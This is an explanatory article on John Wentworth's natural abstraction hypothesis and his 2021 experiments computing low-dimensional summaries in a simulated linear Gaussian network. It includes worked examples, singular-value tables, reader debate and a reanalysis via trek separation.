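# Early numerical experiments on the natural abstraction hypothesis, 2020 to 2022

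## The hypothesis and the experiments proposed to test it

John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to build AI systems that do what people want), developed the natural abstraction hypothesis in a series of essays between 2019 and 2021. He starts from the observation that almost none of an object's microscopic detail affects things far away from it. A short summary can capture the detail that does. He conjectures that people's everyday concepts are summaries of this kind, and that very different learners, including artificial ones, would arrive at roughly the same concepts.

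Much of the hypothesis can be tested by calculation. A simulated system has no hidden parts, so a researcher can in principle compute which of its details matter at a distance, then train a model on the same system and look inside the model for the same quantities. In April 2021, Wentworth proposed doing this. Later attempts used a small linear network, chaotic systems, the Game of Life and neural networks.

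### A gas in a box

A few litres of air contain about 10^23 molecules, and describing them fully takes six numbers per molecule, three for position and three for velocity. Nearly all of those numbers lose their predictive value almost immediately because the motion is chaotic. Wentworth explained in *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, that each collision in a system of bouncing balls roughly doubles the uncertainty about a ball's direction. Thirty doublings turn a nanometre into about a metre, and a molecule in air collides billions of times a second.

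Chaos does not affect the quantities that the motion conserves. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) lists three such quantities for balls that bounce without losing energy in a sealed box: the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box. These three are enough to calculate the pressure on the far wall an hour from now, and the other 6 × 10^23 numbers describing the system do not improve the prediction. This is why the ideal gas law can relate pressure to volume, particle number and temperature without tracking individual molecules.

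He finds that a few variables are also enough to summarize less tidy objects. A gear consists of an enormous number of vibrating atoms, but its rotation angle is enough to predict the rest of the gearbox. The speed of a sled could depend on billions of things, including the phase of the moon, but experimenters get a consistent speed by controlling perhaps a dozen. Six numbers specify a water bottle's position and orientation, plus a few more if the lid can open.

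The gas is a weak test, though, because physicists found its three numbers long before anyone sought a theory of abstraction. A real test needs systems where the answer is not already known.

### Three claims, three experiments

In the April 2021 proposal Wentworth split the hypothesis into three claims and paired each with a kind of experiment.

The first claim, which he called abstractability, was that for most physical systems, all the information relevant far away fits in a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system. He proposed to test this by running a reasonably detailed low-level simulation of something realistic, computing the information one part gives about distant parts, and checking whether that information is low-dimensional.

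The second claim, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the abstractions people use in day-to-day thought and language. It can be tested with the same simulation and calculation, by checking whether a person recognises the output. For some concepts, the claim looks doubtful even before testing. A commenter on one of Wentworth's earlier essays listed "emotion", "grammar" and "running" as ideas that correspond to no persistent physical structure, and the reply conceded the point. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth said that his framework could not yet handle mathematical concepts such as a group or a field at all, because it rests on probabilities.

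Filan pressed him about whales, which people once classed as fish. Wentworth answered that words refer to clusters of similar things, and that a whale sits at the edge of two clusters. He also allowed that some human concepts may not match natural boundaries at all. He said a sign of this would be a word that confuses people whenever they try to use it with each other. Somebody could check for that confusion, but it occurs in human conversation, so a simulation can't test for it.

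The third claim, convergence, is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries. To test this, an experimenter would train a predictor or an agent in a simulated environment with known abstractions, then look for those abstractions inside the trained system. Wentworth regarded convergence as the more mathematical of the claims. He wanted to prove it, and to use experiments to find out which theorems are true. Good performance alone cannot guarantee convergence. As he pointed out to Filan, a system could encrypt its inputs, decrypt its outputs, and still behave optimally even though its internals look like noise. He expected the missing condition to be some mixture of robustness (strategies that still work when the data change a little) and breadth (solutions that survive small changes to the system's own parameters).

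A reader who reviewed the proposal on LessWrong, the forum where Wentworth published it, complained that it did not spell out what would count as success or failure. The complaint is fair, because the proposal sets no threshold for how small a summary must be. Reducing 10^23 numbers to three is clearly a success, but a ten-dimensional summary of a simulation with a few hundred variables could count as either a success or a failure.

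### What exactly is a summary?

All three experiments depend on one quantity, which Wentworth defined using Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a directed graph without cycles, in which each node is a variable that depends on its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and on independent noise. Physical systems suit this description because what happens at one place depends directly only on what happened nearby a moment before.

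The graph also gives a meaning to "far away". A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables inside it independent of those outside. A shell of space around an object, followed through time, is a Markov blanket, because nothing inside can affect the outside except through the shell. Wentworth pictures many nested shells, and something is far from the object when many of them lie between the two. Filan objected that shells can be packed loosely or tightly, so counting them doesn't measure a definite distance. Wentworth agreed and said his theorems concern only the limit as one moves ever further out. A finite simulation has no such limit, so whoever runs it has to decide how many steps count as far. Direction can matter too. A house with an antenna that beams a television programme along one line shares far more information with the air on that line than with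 the air behind the antenna, so shells drawn along different directions give different summaries.

*Pointing to a Flower*, an essay Wentworth posted in May 2020, divides the variables of a system into three groups. X is the part to summarise, Y is everything far away, and Z is the noisy material in between. A summary is a function f(X) that keeps everything X reveals about Y:

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

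X itself satisfies this equation, so the interesting summary is the smallest one. *Public Static*, from June 2020, constructs it by keeping only the probabilities of the things to be predicted. Two values of X then count as the same exactly when they give the same distribution P(Y | X). The restriction to distant Y is essential because, as Wentworth noted in that essay, anything is a map of anything if one may freely choose which questions the map has to answer, since one can always pick the questions it happens to answer.

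A case with two bits is small enough to work by hand. Let X be two fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1. A noisy relay copies each bit and gets it wrong one time in ten. The distant variable Y is the number of ones among the two copies. If X is 01, then Y is 0 only when the relay copies the first bit correctly and the second incorrectly, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The other probabilities of Y given X can be calculated the same way.

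| X | Y = 0 | Y = 1 | Y = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 01 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| 11 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.81 |

The rows for 01 and 10 are identical because Y does not depend on which coin came up 1. Merging these two values reduces the four states to three classes, and the summary of X is the number of ones in it.

Mutual information quantifies this by measuring how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Without knowing X, the uncertainty about Y is 1.5 bits. Knowing X lowers it to about 0.81 bits on average, so the mutual information is about 0.69 bits. Knowing only the number of ones in X lowers it by the same amount, which confirms that this summary keeps all the information in X about Y.

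If the path is longer, so that each bit passes through ten noisy relays in a row, the last copy is wrong with probability 0.446, close to a coin toss, and the mutual information falls to about 0.008 bits. If Y also includes a third fair bit, which every relay copies without error, a full bit of information about it still reaches the end. The third bit corresponds to the energy in the gas, and the other two correspond to the positions of the molecules.

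The example also shows a weakness in the definition, which keeps distinctions even when they barely help predict Y. After ten relays, the chance that Y shows no ones is 0.307 if the first two bits were 00, 0.247 if they differed and 0.199 if they were 11. Because these probabilities are unequal, the exact definition keeps all three classes. In a system with continuous variables, the exact summary can easily be as large as X itself. Any practical calculation therefore has to measure how much each distinction contributes. Natural latents, which later replaced exact summaries in Wentworth's work, allow for approximation from the start.

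Applied to many parts of a system at once, the definition has a convenient consequence, which Wentworth proves in *Public Static*. Take two parts, X1 and X2, that lie far apart. By definition X2 depends on X1 only through f(X1), so anyone who already knows f(X1) learns nothing more about X2 from the remaining details of X1. The same holds in the other direction, and therefore

P(X1, X2 | f(X1), f(X2)) = P(X1 | f(X1)) · P(X2 | f(X2))

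Distant parts are independent given their summaries, and the result extends to any number of parts as long as no two are close together. On a computer chip, for instance, 0.01 volts and 0.02 volts both count as a logical zero. Once an engineer knows which wires carry zeros and which carry ones, the exact voltage in one corner of the chip gives almost no further information about the exact voltage in another.

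*Pointing to a Flower* uses a thought experiment to address where to draw the boundary around X. A user outlines one flower at the start of a molecular simulation of a garden, and a program has to keep track of it while its molecules turn over and the flower moves and wilts. If the boundary moves with the flower, the arrangement of its cells hardly affects anything outside, and the summary can leave it out. If the boundary stays behind, the flower ends up outside it. The initial cell arrangement then predicts the later cell arrangement "far away", so the summary has to include all of it. Wentworth therefore proposed that an object is a region whose boundary makes the required summary locally as small as possible. Both the whole flower and a single petal pass this test, but the north half of the flower ordinarily does not.

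He acknowledged gaps in the idea. A strange boundary that followed every particle the flower had touched might need an even smaller summary, so he suggested penalizing complex boundaries to exclude it. He was more troubled by perfect determinism, because an observer who knew the state of every molecule would have no uncertainty left for mutual information to measure, yet the concept of a flower should still make sense. To address this, he proposed that a summary must also predict what would happen far away if somebody intervened on the system.

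### The loop and the thermometer

The April 2021 proposal sets out a work plan based on these definitions. Wentworth first needed a practical algorithm for computing summaries in a reasonable range of simulations, because the brute-force method integrates over all the noise variables between X and Y, which is infeasible for all but small systems. The algorithm did not yet need to be fully general or highly precise. He next needed an efficient way to check whether a trained system had learned a given abstraction.

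Once he had both, he would train various systems in various environments and see which abstractions they learned. He would then build a model that explained the results, devise new tests for the model, and repeat the process. Where possible, he would prove that a certain kind of learner must find a certain abstraction, then run the next experiments on cases the theorems did not cover. He admitted in the proposal that he was not yet sure what those theorems should state.

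The goal was a system that provably learns all learnable abstractions in a fairly general class of environments and represents them in a standard, legible form. Wentworth compared this system to a thermometer. The final test of the hypothesis would be to apply it to the real world and see whether it produced recognisable human concepts.

Building the thermometer on simulations first makes later failures easier to interpret. If it were applied to a forest and returned nothing like a tree, the hypothesis could be wrong or the thermometer could be broken, and only a record of success on systems with known answers would help to tell which.

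### What alignment stood to gain

Wentworth bases the case for the project on the observation that people care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly anyone cares about a quantum state as such. What people want therefore depends on variables in their models of the world. Anyone who tries to specify those wants in physical terms, or to convey them to a machine with its own concepts, faces a translation problem.

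If the hypothesis is true, the translation becomes far easier, because a wide range of AI systems would reliably learn approximately the concepts that people use, and researchers could specify those concepts precisely. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth applied the hypothesis to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. He said that researchers with the right mathematics should be able to find natural abstractions represented there.

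His favourite informal evidence is how children learn words. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules for sorting million-bit images into apples and non-apples, and finding the right one by brute force would take about 2^1,000,000 labelled examples. A baby needs only one or two, so something must have narrowed the possibilities beforehand, and natural abstractions are a candidate. The argument shows that learners begin with strong expectations, but not whether those expectations come from the structure of the world, as the hypothesis requires, or from something humans inherit that a machine would not share.

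Wentworth's essay "Alignment By Default" presents the most optimistic version of the case. Evan Hubinger, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism grant-maker, summarised it in the fund's May 2021 grant report. He wrote that there is a non-negligible chance that human abstractions are natural enough for any trained model to use something similar, which would make such a model aligned more or less automatically. Hubinger thought that whether this scenario is true matters greatly for safety strategy, though he did not expect Wentworth's analysis to change his own mind about it much. Even if all three claims held, a system might not be aligned, because it can represent what people value and still pursue something else.

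### From definitions to a first run

The theory came well before the experiments. In *What is Abstraction?*, posted on 6 December 2019, Wentworth already reduces an ideal gas to its temperature, particle number and volume. LessWrong's *Abstraction* index lists more than a dozen of his posts from 2020, including the flower essay of 18 May, *Public Static* on 9 June and *Alignment By Default* on 12 August. The Long-Term Future Fund was already funding this work, according to the page for his essay sequence *Abstraction 2020*.

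No numerical result from 2020 has been found. The flower essay and *Public Static* contain definitions, proofs and thought experiments. In the flower essay, Wentworth acknowledged that he had no working simulation of a flower to test his idea on and was unlikely to have one soon. He suggested a wave as an easier substitute, since a wave also moves, changes shape and is made of different particles over time.

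The Long-Term Future Fund paid for the experimental phase in its spring 2021 round, giving Wentworth $35,000 to develop tools for testing the hypothesis. Four of the fund's six managers gave the application the highest possible score. The payout date was 2 April, and the proposal followed on 6 April, with a commitment of at least six months' work.

Wentworth published his first calculation on 15 April, nine days after the proposal. To make it tractable, he chose a network in which every variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus noise. In May he presented the theory at a workshop that brought together category theorists and AI safety researchers, documented on the Topos Institute's page *Finding the Right Abstractions* (2021). His slides, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, include a list of singular values, which measure the strength of the separate channels of covariance between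 two groups of variables. The values drop from about 598,000 to 121 to 0.19.

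## Measuring the summary in a simulated linear network

The singular values on Wentworth's slides come from a simulation he described in his 15 April post, *Computing Natural Abstractions* (Wentworth, 2021). He picked two groups of nodes far apart in a large random network and counted how many numbers are needed to summarize all the information the first group contains about the second.

In an arbitrary Bayes net, finding which values of X give the same distribution over Y is #P-hard, which computer scientists expect to be even harder than NP-hard. If every relationship is linear and all the noise is Gaussian (normally distributed), standard matrix operations can solve the problem. Wentworth expects such a model to approximate any system with smooth dynamics and small noise. He suggests picturing a solid object in a heat bath, whose small chunks exert elastic forces on each other while thermal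 motion jostles them.

### Building the network

The network has 50,000 nodes, which Wentworth connected with a Delaunay triangulation. This standard method joins scattered points in a plane into triangles, drawing a triangle through three points only if no other point lies inside the circle through them. The edges therefore link nearby nodes and never cross, and a node has just under six neighbours on average.

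Each edge has a direction and a weight, and Wentworth drew the weights from a normal distribution with variance 2/3. Each node's value is the weighted sum of its parents' values plus its own noise term. The noise terms are independent and have the same variance.

Wentworth doesn't specify how he placed the points, how he directed the edges or how large the noise was, so anyone repeating the experiment has to choose these. The size of the noise doesn't matter, since it multiplies every covariance by the same factor. Directing every edge from the lower-numbered point to the higher guarantees that there are no cycles, but if the points are numbered at random, long directed paths become very rare and little information can travel. Numbering the points from left to right avoids this.

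A neighbourhood consists of a central node and every node within a chosen number of steps of it, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Wentworth picked three at random, each with roughly 110 nodes; the first two had 109 and 129. On a regular triangular grid, 91 nodes lie within five steps of the centre and 127 within six, so these neighbourhoods probably extend about five or six steps from their centres. The whole network is a couple of hundred nodes across, which leaves plenty of room between them.

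### From weights to covariances

Covariance measures how far two variables move together, and in this network it follows directly from the weights. Let x be the list of all 50,000 values and e the list of noise terms. Let W be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the weight on the arrow from node j to node i, or zero if there is no such arrow. The whole network is then one equation:

x = Wx + e

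Solving it for x gives

x = Te, where T = (I − W)⁻¹ = I + W + W² + W³ + …

Here I is the identity matrix. The series ends after finitely many terms because the graph has no cycles. W² covers paths with two arrows, W³ covers paths with three, and so on. The entry of T in row i and column j is therefore the total effect on node i of one unit of noise at node j. It is the sum, over all directed paths from j to i, of the product of the weights along each path.

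If each noise term has variance s², the covariance matrix of the network is

Cov[x] = s² T Tᵀ

where Tᵀ is T with its rows and columns swapped. Two nodes covary to the extent that noise from the same sources reaches both of them. Suppose A feeds B with weight 0.5, B feeds C with weight 0.8, and every noise term has variance 1. One unit of noise at A arrives at B as 0.5 and at C as 0.4, which contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the covariance of B and C. Noise at B contributes a further 1 × 0.8, so the total is 1.

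The full covariance matrix would have 2.5 billion entries and take about 20 gigabytes to store. The experiment needs only the block that links two neighbourhoods. If T_X and T_Y are the rows of T belonging to the nodes in X and Y, that block is

Cov[X, Y] = s² T_X T_Yᵀ

For the first pair, T has 109 rows and 129 columns. Each row is the solution of one set of linear equations, which is quick to solve because W has fewer than 150,000 nonzero entries.

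### Counting the channels

This block is enough to determine the size of the summary. When X and Y are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, knowing X shifts the expected value of Y to

E[Y | X] = Cov[Y, X] Cov[X, X]⁻¹ X

and leaves Y with a spread that is the same for every value of X. Two values of X therefore give the same distribution over Y exactly when they give the same expected value. If the block linking X and Y has rank k, meaning that k independent patterns are enough to build all its rows, the expected value depends on X through only k weighted sums. Those k sums are the summary.

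A singular value decomposition, or SVD, finds the patterns and ranks them by strength. It starts by looking for one weighted sum of the variables in X and one of the variables in Y that have the largest possible covariance, with the weights in each sum scaled so that their squares add up to 1. That covariance is the first singular value, and the two lists of weights are the first left and right singular vectors. The search then starts again, but the new weights on each side must be at right angles to the ones already found. This continues until the smaller neighbourhood runs out of directions. Written out, the decomposition is

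Cov[X, Y] = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

where the σs are the singular values, the us are weights on X and the vs are weights on Y. The rank is the number of singular values that differ from zero.

A small case shows how a bottleneck appears in the numbers. Take three independent variables x1, x2 and x3, each with variance 1. They feed a single relay, which carries x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3 plus noise. Two distant variables depend only on the relay: y1 is three times its value and y2 is four times its value, each with extra noise. The covariances are:

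| | y1 | y2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 3 | 4 |
| x2 | 6 | 8 |
| x3 | 6 | 8 |

Every row is a multiple of the first, so the rank is 1. The SVD returns one nonzero singular value, 15, with weights (1/3, 2/3, 2/3) on the x variables. These weights are proportional to those in the relay's sum. Noise in the relay and in the ys makes the prediction less accurate, but it doesn't change any number in the table.

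Wentworth interprets the left singular vectors in the big network as the weights of the summary variables, as in the small case. This interpretation is exact in the small case because the x variables are independent and have equal variance. In the big network, nodes within one neighbourhood are correlated, so the exact weights also depend on Cov[X, X], and the size of a singular value does not by itself measure information.

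### About three channels out of a hundred

Wentworth printed the ten largest singular values for neighbourhoods 1 and 2, and again for neighbourhoods 1 and 3. The table also gives each value as a fraction of the largest in its column, because rounding error scales with the largest value.

| Rank | Pair 1–2 | Fraction of largest | Pair 1–3 | Fraction of largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.99 × 10⁵ | 1 | 7.50 × 10¹¹ | 1 |
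| 2 | 122 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.88 × 10¹⁰ | 0.078 |
| 3 | 0.192 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.51 × 10⁸ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | 1.03 × 10⁻³ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.24 × 10³ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 5 | 2.02 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 14.6 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 6 | 1.06 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.53 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 7 | 5.35 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.9 × 10⁻¹² | 0.102 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 8 | 4.95 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.0180 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 9 | 2.56 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 5.90 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
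| 10 | 2.17 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3.52 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Ordinary double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so values near 10⁻¹⁶ of the largest are indistinguishable from zero. That leaves at most seven channels for the first pair and eight for the second. But in Wentworth's experience, a calculation like an SVD often loses half its digits, so he usually trusts results only down to about 10⁻⁸ of the largest value. Three channels in each pair are above that threshold, and three is his best guess for the size of the summary.

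The count depends on the tolerance. Rerunning the calculation with more digits would show which of the middle values are real, but Wentworth doesn't report doing so. Either way, eight is small compared with the 109 variables in the neighbourhood.

Wentworth then checked whether the summary of neighbourhood 1 stays the same when it is computed against a different distant neighbourhood. Each pair of neighbourhoods gives its own vectors of weights on the nodes of neighbourhood 1, and he computed the correlations between the two sets. The first vectors from the two pairs correlated at about 0.996, as did the second vectors. The next few correlations were also large, and the rest fell to the level of noise. Two random vectors over 109 variables would typically correlate at about 0.1, so chance can't explain the match. Wentworth concluded that three variables probably hold everything in neighbourhood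 1 that is relevant to either of the other two neighbourhoods, and that two of the three are the same in both cases.

Wentworth's slides from May label a comparison of singular vectors "1-2 vs 2-3", which would make neighbourhood 2 the shared one, but in the April post the shared one is neighbourhood 1. He may have made both comparisons, or one label may be a mistake.

The printed numbers come from one run of the script, and Wentworth describes other runs as usually pretty similar. The summary sometimes had two, four or five dimensions instead of three, and the number of matching directions also varied. The main failures came when the randomly chosen neighbourhoods overlapped or lay very close together, as the hypothesis would predict. He doesn't report how many runs he did or how the results were distributed, so it's hard to judge how often the results were less favourable.

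These results are relevant to abstractability, the claim that a short summary exists. They provide little evidence about human concepts, since nobody has everyday words for the parts of a random graph.

### Is the summary just the boundary?

A low count might only mean that the SVD had recovered the nodes on the neighbourhood's boundary. These nodes form a Markov blanket, so they are already a summary, and they stay the same whichever distant neighbourhood is used for comparison.

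The sizes already make this unlikely. A neighbourhood six steps wide on a regular triangular grid has 36 nodes on its rim, about ten times as many as there are channels. (Strictly, a Markov blanket in a directed graph may need the two outermost layers, because learning the value of a node makes its parents dependent on each other. That only widens the gap.)

Wentworth also tested the idea directly by fixing the central node, increasing the radius one step at a time, and counting the boundary variables and the summary variables. In what he calls a typical run, the number of boundary variables kept growing while the number of summary variables stayed flat. If the method had only been finding the boundary, the two counts would have grown together.

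In a note to himself under the post, Wentworth wrote that the summary's size seemed basically constant as the neighbourhood grew, and that some generalisation of the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem probably applied. That theorem shows that, under certain conditions, a summary of fixed size can hold everything relevant in a growing data set only if the data come from a special class of probability distributions. One reader doubted that the pattern would hold in two or three dimensions.

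### Why a planar graph?

The Erdős-Rényi graph, the usual random graph in mathematics, links any two nodes with the same small probability, regardless of where they are. With 50,000 nodes and six links per node, a typical pair is about six steps apart, and this distance grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes. In a planar mesh of the same size, a typical pair is a hundred or more steps apart.

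Wentworth thinks the planar mesh is the better model of physical systems, where influences usually pass through intermediate things nearby. He argues that even social networks and biochemical regulatory networks, which resemble Erdős-Rényi graphs more than most real systems do, have clusters and modules that make their connections more local than those in a random graph.

He ran the experiment on Erdős-Rényi graphs anyway. He said it worked surprisingly well, given that the neighbourhoods were only a few steps apart. The summaries had about 10 or 12 variables, compared with two to four in the planar runs. The directions found from different vantage points matched only some of the time.

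These runs are the nearest the experiment has to a control group. They show that the method can return a larger number when few parts of the network are far apart, which makes the small numbers from the planar graph more meaningful. They also show that a summary can be fairly short without being shared across the network. Whether the summary is shared became unreliable in these runs, and this matters more for the hypothesis than its length because a concept has to be useful from many vantage points.

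### Why weights with a variance of 2/3?

The size of the weights could also have decided the outcome. If they are small enough, noise wipes out all information over a distance and the summary is empty. If they are large enough, one pattern dominates the whole network and the summary is a single number. Wentworth calls both cases boring because a short summary is guaranteed. He set the variance at 2/3, where he placed the boundary between the two regimes, because he expected that something more complicated could happen there. He inferred that a system that abstracts well at this boundary should abstract well everywhere.

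It's a sensible way to pick a hard case, but he gives no numbers from other weights to locate the boundary. A rough calculation suggests that 2/3 is on the strong side of it. A node in a planar triangulation has just under three parents on average. Averaged over draws of the weights, each parent passes on 2/3 of its variance, so a node has about twice the variance of a typical parent, plus its own noise. By this measure, the boundary would be at about 1/3. But a few draws with very large weights dominate the average and exaggerate the growth, so the boundary in a typical network is somewhat higher.

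The printed singular values also suggest growth. A largest value of 7.5 × 10¹¹ between two groups of about 110 nodes implies typical covariances of several billion. If the noise had a variance of 1, some nodes in those neighbourhoods must have fluctuated tens of thousands of times more widely than the noise that drove them. Growth of only about 12 per cent per step would produce this over a hundred steps, so the network could still be fairly close to the boundary. But supporting the claim that it sat at the critical point, and that the result therefore carries over to all other weights, would require a series of runs at different variances. These would be easy to add because the network takes little compute to simulate.

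### Questions from readers

One commenter asked whether the second neighbourhood was necessary, and guessed that applying principal component analysis (PCA) inside one neighbourhood would give nearly the same summary. PCA finds the directions in which a single set of variables varies most. The first component might be a kind of average over the neighbourhood, and the second a difference between its top and bottom.

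Wentworth thought this would roughly work if the neighbourhood was big enough to contain several chunks far apart from each other. Noise inside the neighbourhood stops most information from travelling, so whatever reaches one chunk from another is also likely to reach the outside. He also suggested pooling a neighbourhood with many distant ones and running PCA on the collection, since all the variables that carry the shared summary would vary together.

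The commenter agreed but worried that in small neighbourhoods, PCA would also pick up internal activity that never becomes visible outside. Designed systems could also be a problem, because engineers keep noise low and remove redundancy, while PCA relies on information being repeated. Comparing a neighbourhood with something far away should avoid both problems. Neither reported running the comparison, so the guess about averages and differences is still untested.

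Another question was whether Wentworth had tried two or three dimensions of space. If one axis of the plane represents time, only one dimension is left for space, and separate streams of information can't cross without meeting. Wentworth pointed to the Erdős-Rényi runs. Such graphs fit naturally only into spaces of quite high dimension, and he expected ordinary space to give results at least as good. That expectation is reasonable, but those runs needed 10 or 12 variables and often failed to agree on which ones. They don't show whether a three-dimensional mesh would behave more like the plane or the random graph.

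One commenter asked about optimised systems, such as living things and machines, which hold certain quantities steady by adjusting many parts at once. Random weights would rarely produce such coordination, so the commenter proposed adding it by picking a node X upstream of a node Y, using the known network to work out the weights at X that keep Y as close to zero as possible, and repeating this for many pairs. Wentworth warned that a linear model becomes boring when either X or Y is a single number. The commenter replied that many boring controllers could still make the graph more realistic.

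Wentworth expected optimisation to favour natural abstractions. If an optimiser's objective depends on some function of X, the optimiser will carry information about that function to wherever it is used. If the whole optimisation process is treated as the system, many variables throughout it adjust to serve the objective, so the objective itself is probably a natural abstraction. He admitted that he hadn't worked out all the mathematics. His method also has a practical difficulty, because a perfectly controlled variable doesn't vary. It therefore has no covariance with anything, and an SVD would miss it.

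A reader also asked when he had first run the simulation. He answered that it was two or three weeks earlier, before he published the project proposal on 6 April, so he already had one favourable result by then. He also said he had strongly expected the simulation to work since at least December 2020, when he gave a talk containing all the ideas.

### What the method was for

Wentworth mainly hoped the linear network would yield theoretical ideas that carried over to other systems, but he also saw direct uses. He expected that one could find the abstractions in a physical system by computing covariances between distant regions, provided the noise was small and there was enough friction to keep it small. The method would apply to a neural network only if a linear approximation described the network very well and it was large and deep enough for most of its parts to be far apart. In the September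 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he described the linear result as a working proof of concept. He had hoped to extend it to more complex systems, but chaos became an obstacle.

Wentworth (2023) returned to the same kind of calculation two years later in *A quick-and-dirty test for relatively-low-dimensional interaction in an example system*, this time for the gravitational pull of one cluster of particles on another. He scattered one cluster at random in a cube with sides of length 1 and the other in an identical cube shifted by 2 along each axis. His printed code uses 500 particles in the first cluster and 450 in the second. The system has no noise, so he replaced the covariance matrix with a Jacobian, a table of how much the gravitational potential at each particle in the second cluster changes when any coordinate of a particle in the first changes slightly.

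The singular values fell in steps. A handful of components captured the potentials to within a relative error of very roughly 14 per cent. Adding more then helped little until there were enough to reach the next step down, and at about 120 components the singular values were down to the level of numerical error. That is far fewer than the first cluster's 1,500 coordinates, but still many more than three. Wentworth would have expected three numbers, the position of the centre of mass, to be enough if the clusters had been very far apart, but their nearest corners are less than two cube-lengths apart.

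## Reading the singular values correctly

Wentworth's estimate that three variables summarize a neighbourhood assumes that the smaller singular values are really zero and that a large singular value means a lot of information. Neither assumption has to be true, and we can use standard statistical results to check both against the numbers he published in *Computing Natural Abstractions*. This analysis, which he did not do himself, leaves the number three much less certain than the existence of some fairly short summary.

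### When does a small number count as zero?

The exact rank of a matrix is its number of nonzero singular values, but rounding errors make exact zeros hard to recognise. Numerical analysts therefore usually choose a tolerance and count the values above it to get the numerical rank. According to *Fast estimation of approximate matrix ranks using spectral densities* (2016), this makes sense when small errors have disturbed a low-rank matrix, or when the relevant information lies in only a few dimensions. Numerical rank also replaces exact rank when the singular values keep shrinking without reaching zero, which *Low-rank matrix completion by Riemannian optimization* (2012) describes as common when approximating functions and solutions of partial differential equations.

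*Fast randomized numerical rank estimation for numerically low-rank matrices* (2021) explains that the count is reliable if the singular values have a wide gap, because any tolerance inside the gap gives the same count. When there is no such gap, *Simple Approximate Varieties for Sets of Empirical Points* (2010) calls the numerical rank "somewhat arbitrary". Wentworth's two lists give the following counts at different tolerances, which are fractions of the largest singular value.

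| Tolerance | Pair 1–2 | Pair 1–3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1 | 2 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2 | 3 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 3 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 3 | 3 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 | 4 |
| 10⁻¹² | 7 | 6 |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 7 | 8 |

For pair 1–3, a count of three is well supported. The third value is about 112,000 times the fourth, and every tolerance from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ gives a count of three. For pair 1–2, the third value is only 186 times the fourth. The widest gap is between the seventh and eighth values, which differ by a factor of about 11,000, and this suggests a count of seven.

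In that pair, the fourth to seventh values may well be real, because they are at least 10,000 times larger than the last three, which are at the level of rounding error. He also found that a few singular vectors beyond the second matched between the two pairs, and rounding errors would be unlikely to produce such a match. But errors can also build up before the SVD, while the computer is solving for the effect of each noise term.

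### How many channels does the graph allow?

The graph determines the exact rank, so nobody has to guess it from the singular values. Sullivant, Talaska and Draisma (2008) proved the theorem this relies on in *Trek separation for Gaussian graphical models*.

Covariance between two nodes, X and Y, comes from noise that reaches both. Sullivant and his co-authors use the term "trek" for the route, which consists of two directed paths from the same node, one ending at X and the other at Y. Either path may have no edges, so an ordinary directed path from X to Y is also a trek.

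Now choose a set of nodes C_X to block the paths ending in X, and a set C_Y to block the paths ending in Y. The two sets separate X from Y if, for every trek, C_X blocks the path to X or C_Y blocks the path to Y. The theorem states that

rank Cov[X, Y] ≤ the smallest possible total size of C_X and C_Y

and that the two sides are equal for generic weights. "Generic" rules out only special combinations of weights, such as those that make two paths cancel exactly. Weights drawn from a normal distribution have zero probability of forming one of these combinations. (Equal noise variances are not a special case either, because rescaling the variables can equalise the noise without changing the rank.)

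If all treks pass through a single relay on their way to Y, that relay separates the two groups and the rank is 1. Wentworth's mesh has no such bottleneck. Suppose it were a regular triangular grid with every edge pointing rightwards, and Y lay to the right of X. Every trek would then enter Y through a node with a parent outside Y. The exact rank can't exceed the number of such nodes, which is 21 for a neighbourhood that extends five steps from its centre and 25 for one that extends six. The rank is probably not much lower, because the mesh between the neighbourhoods is wider than they are and has no narrower place to block the treks.

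This estimate is rough because the real mesh is irregular and Wentworth didn't specify how he directed the edges, but it suggests that the exact rank is around 20. If so, the count of three reflects fast decay, and most of the other channels are too weak for double-precision arithmetic to detect. Fast decay is expected over a long distance because each step through the mesh multiplies different patterns by different factors on average, so the ratio between the strongest pattern and the others grows exponentially.

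The theorem also changes how to read Wentworth's boundary test, in which the summary did not grow with the neighbourhood. In the regular grid, a neighbourhood of radius r has 4r + 1 entry nodes, so the exact rank should grow with the boundary, even though the number of patterns above the tolerance stayed flat.

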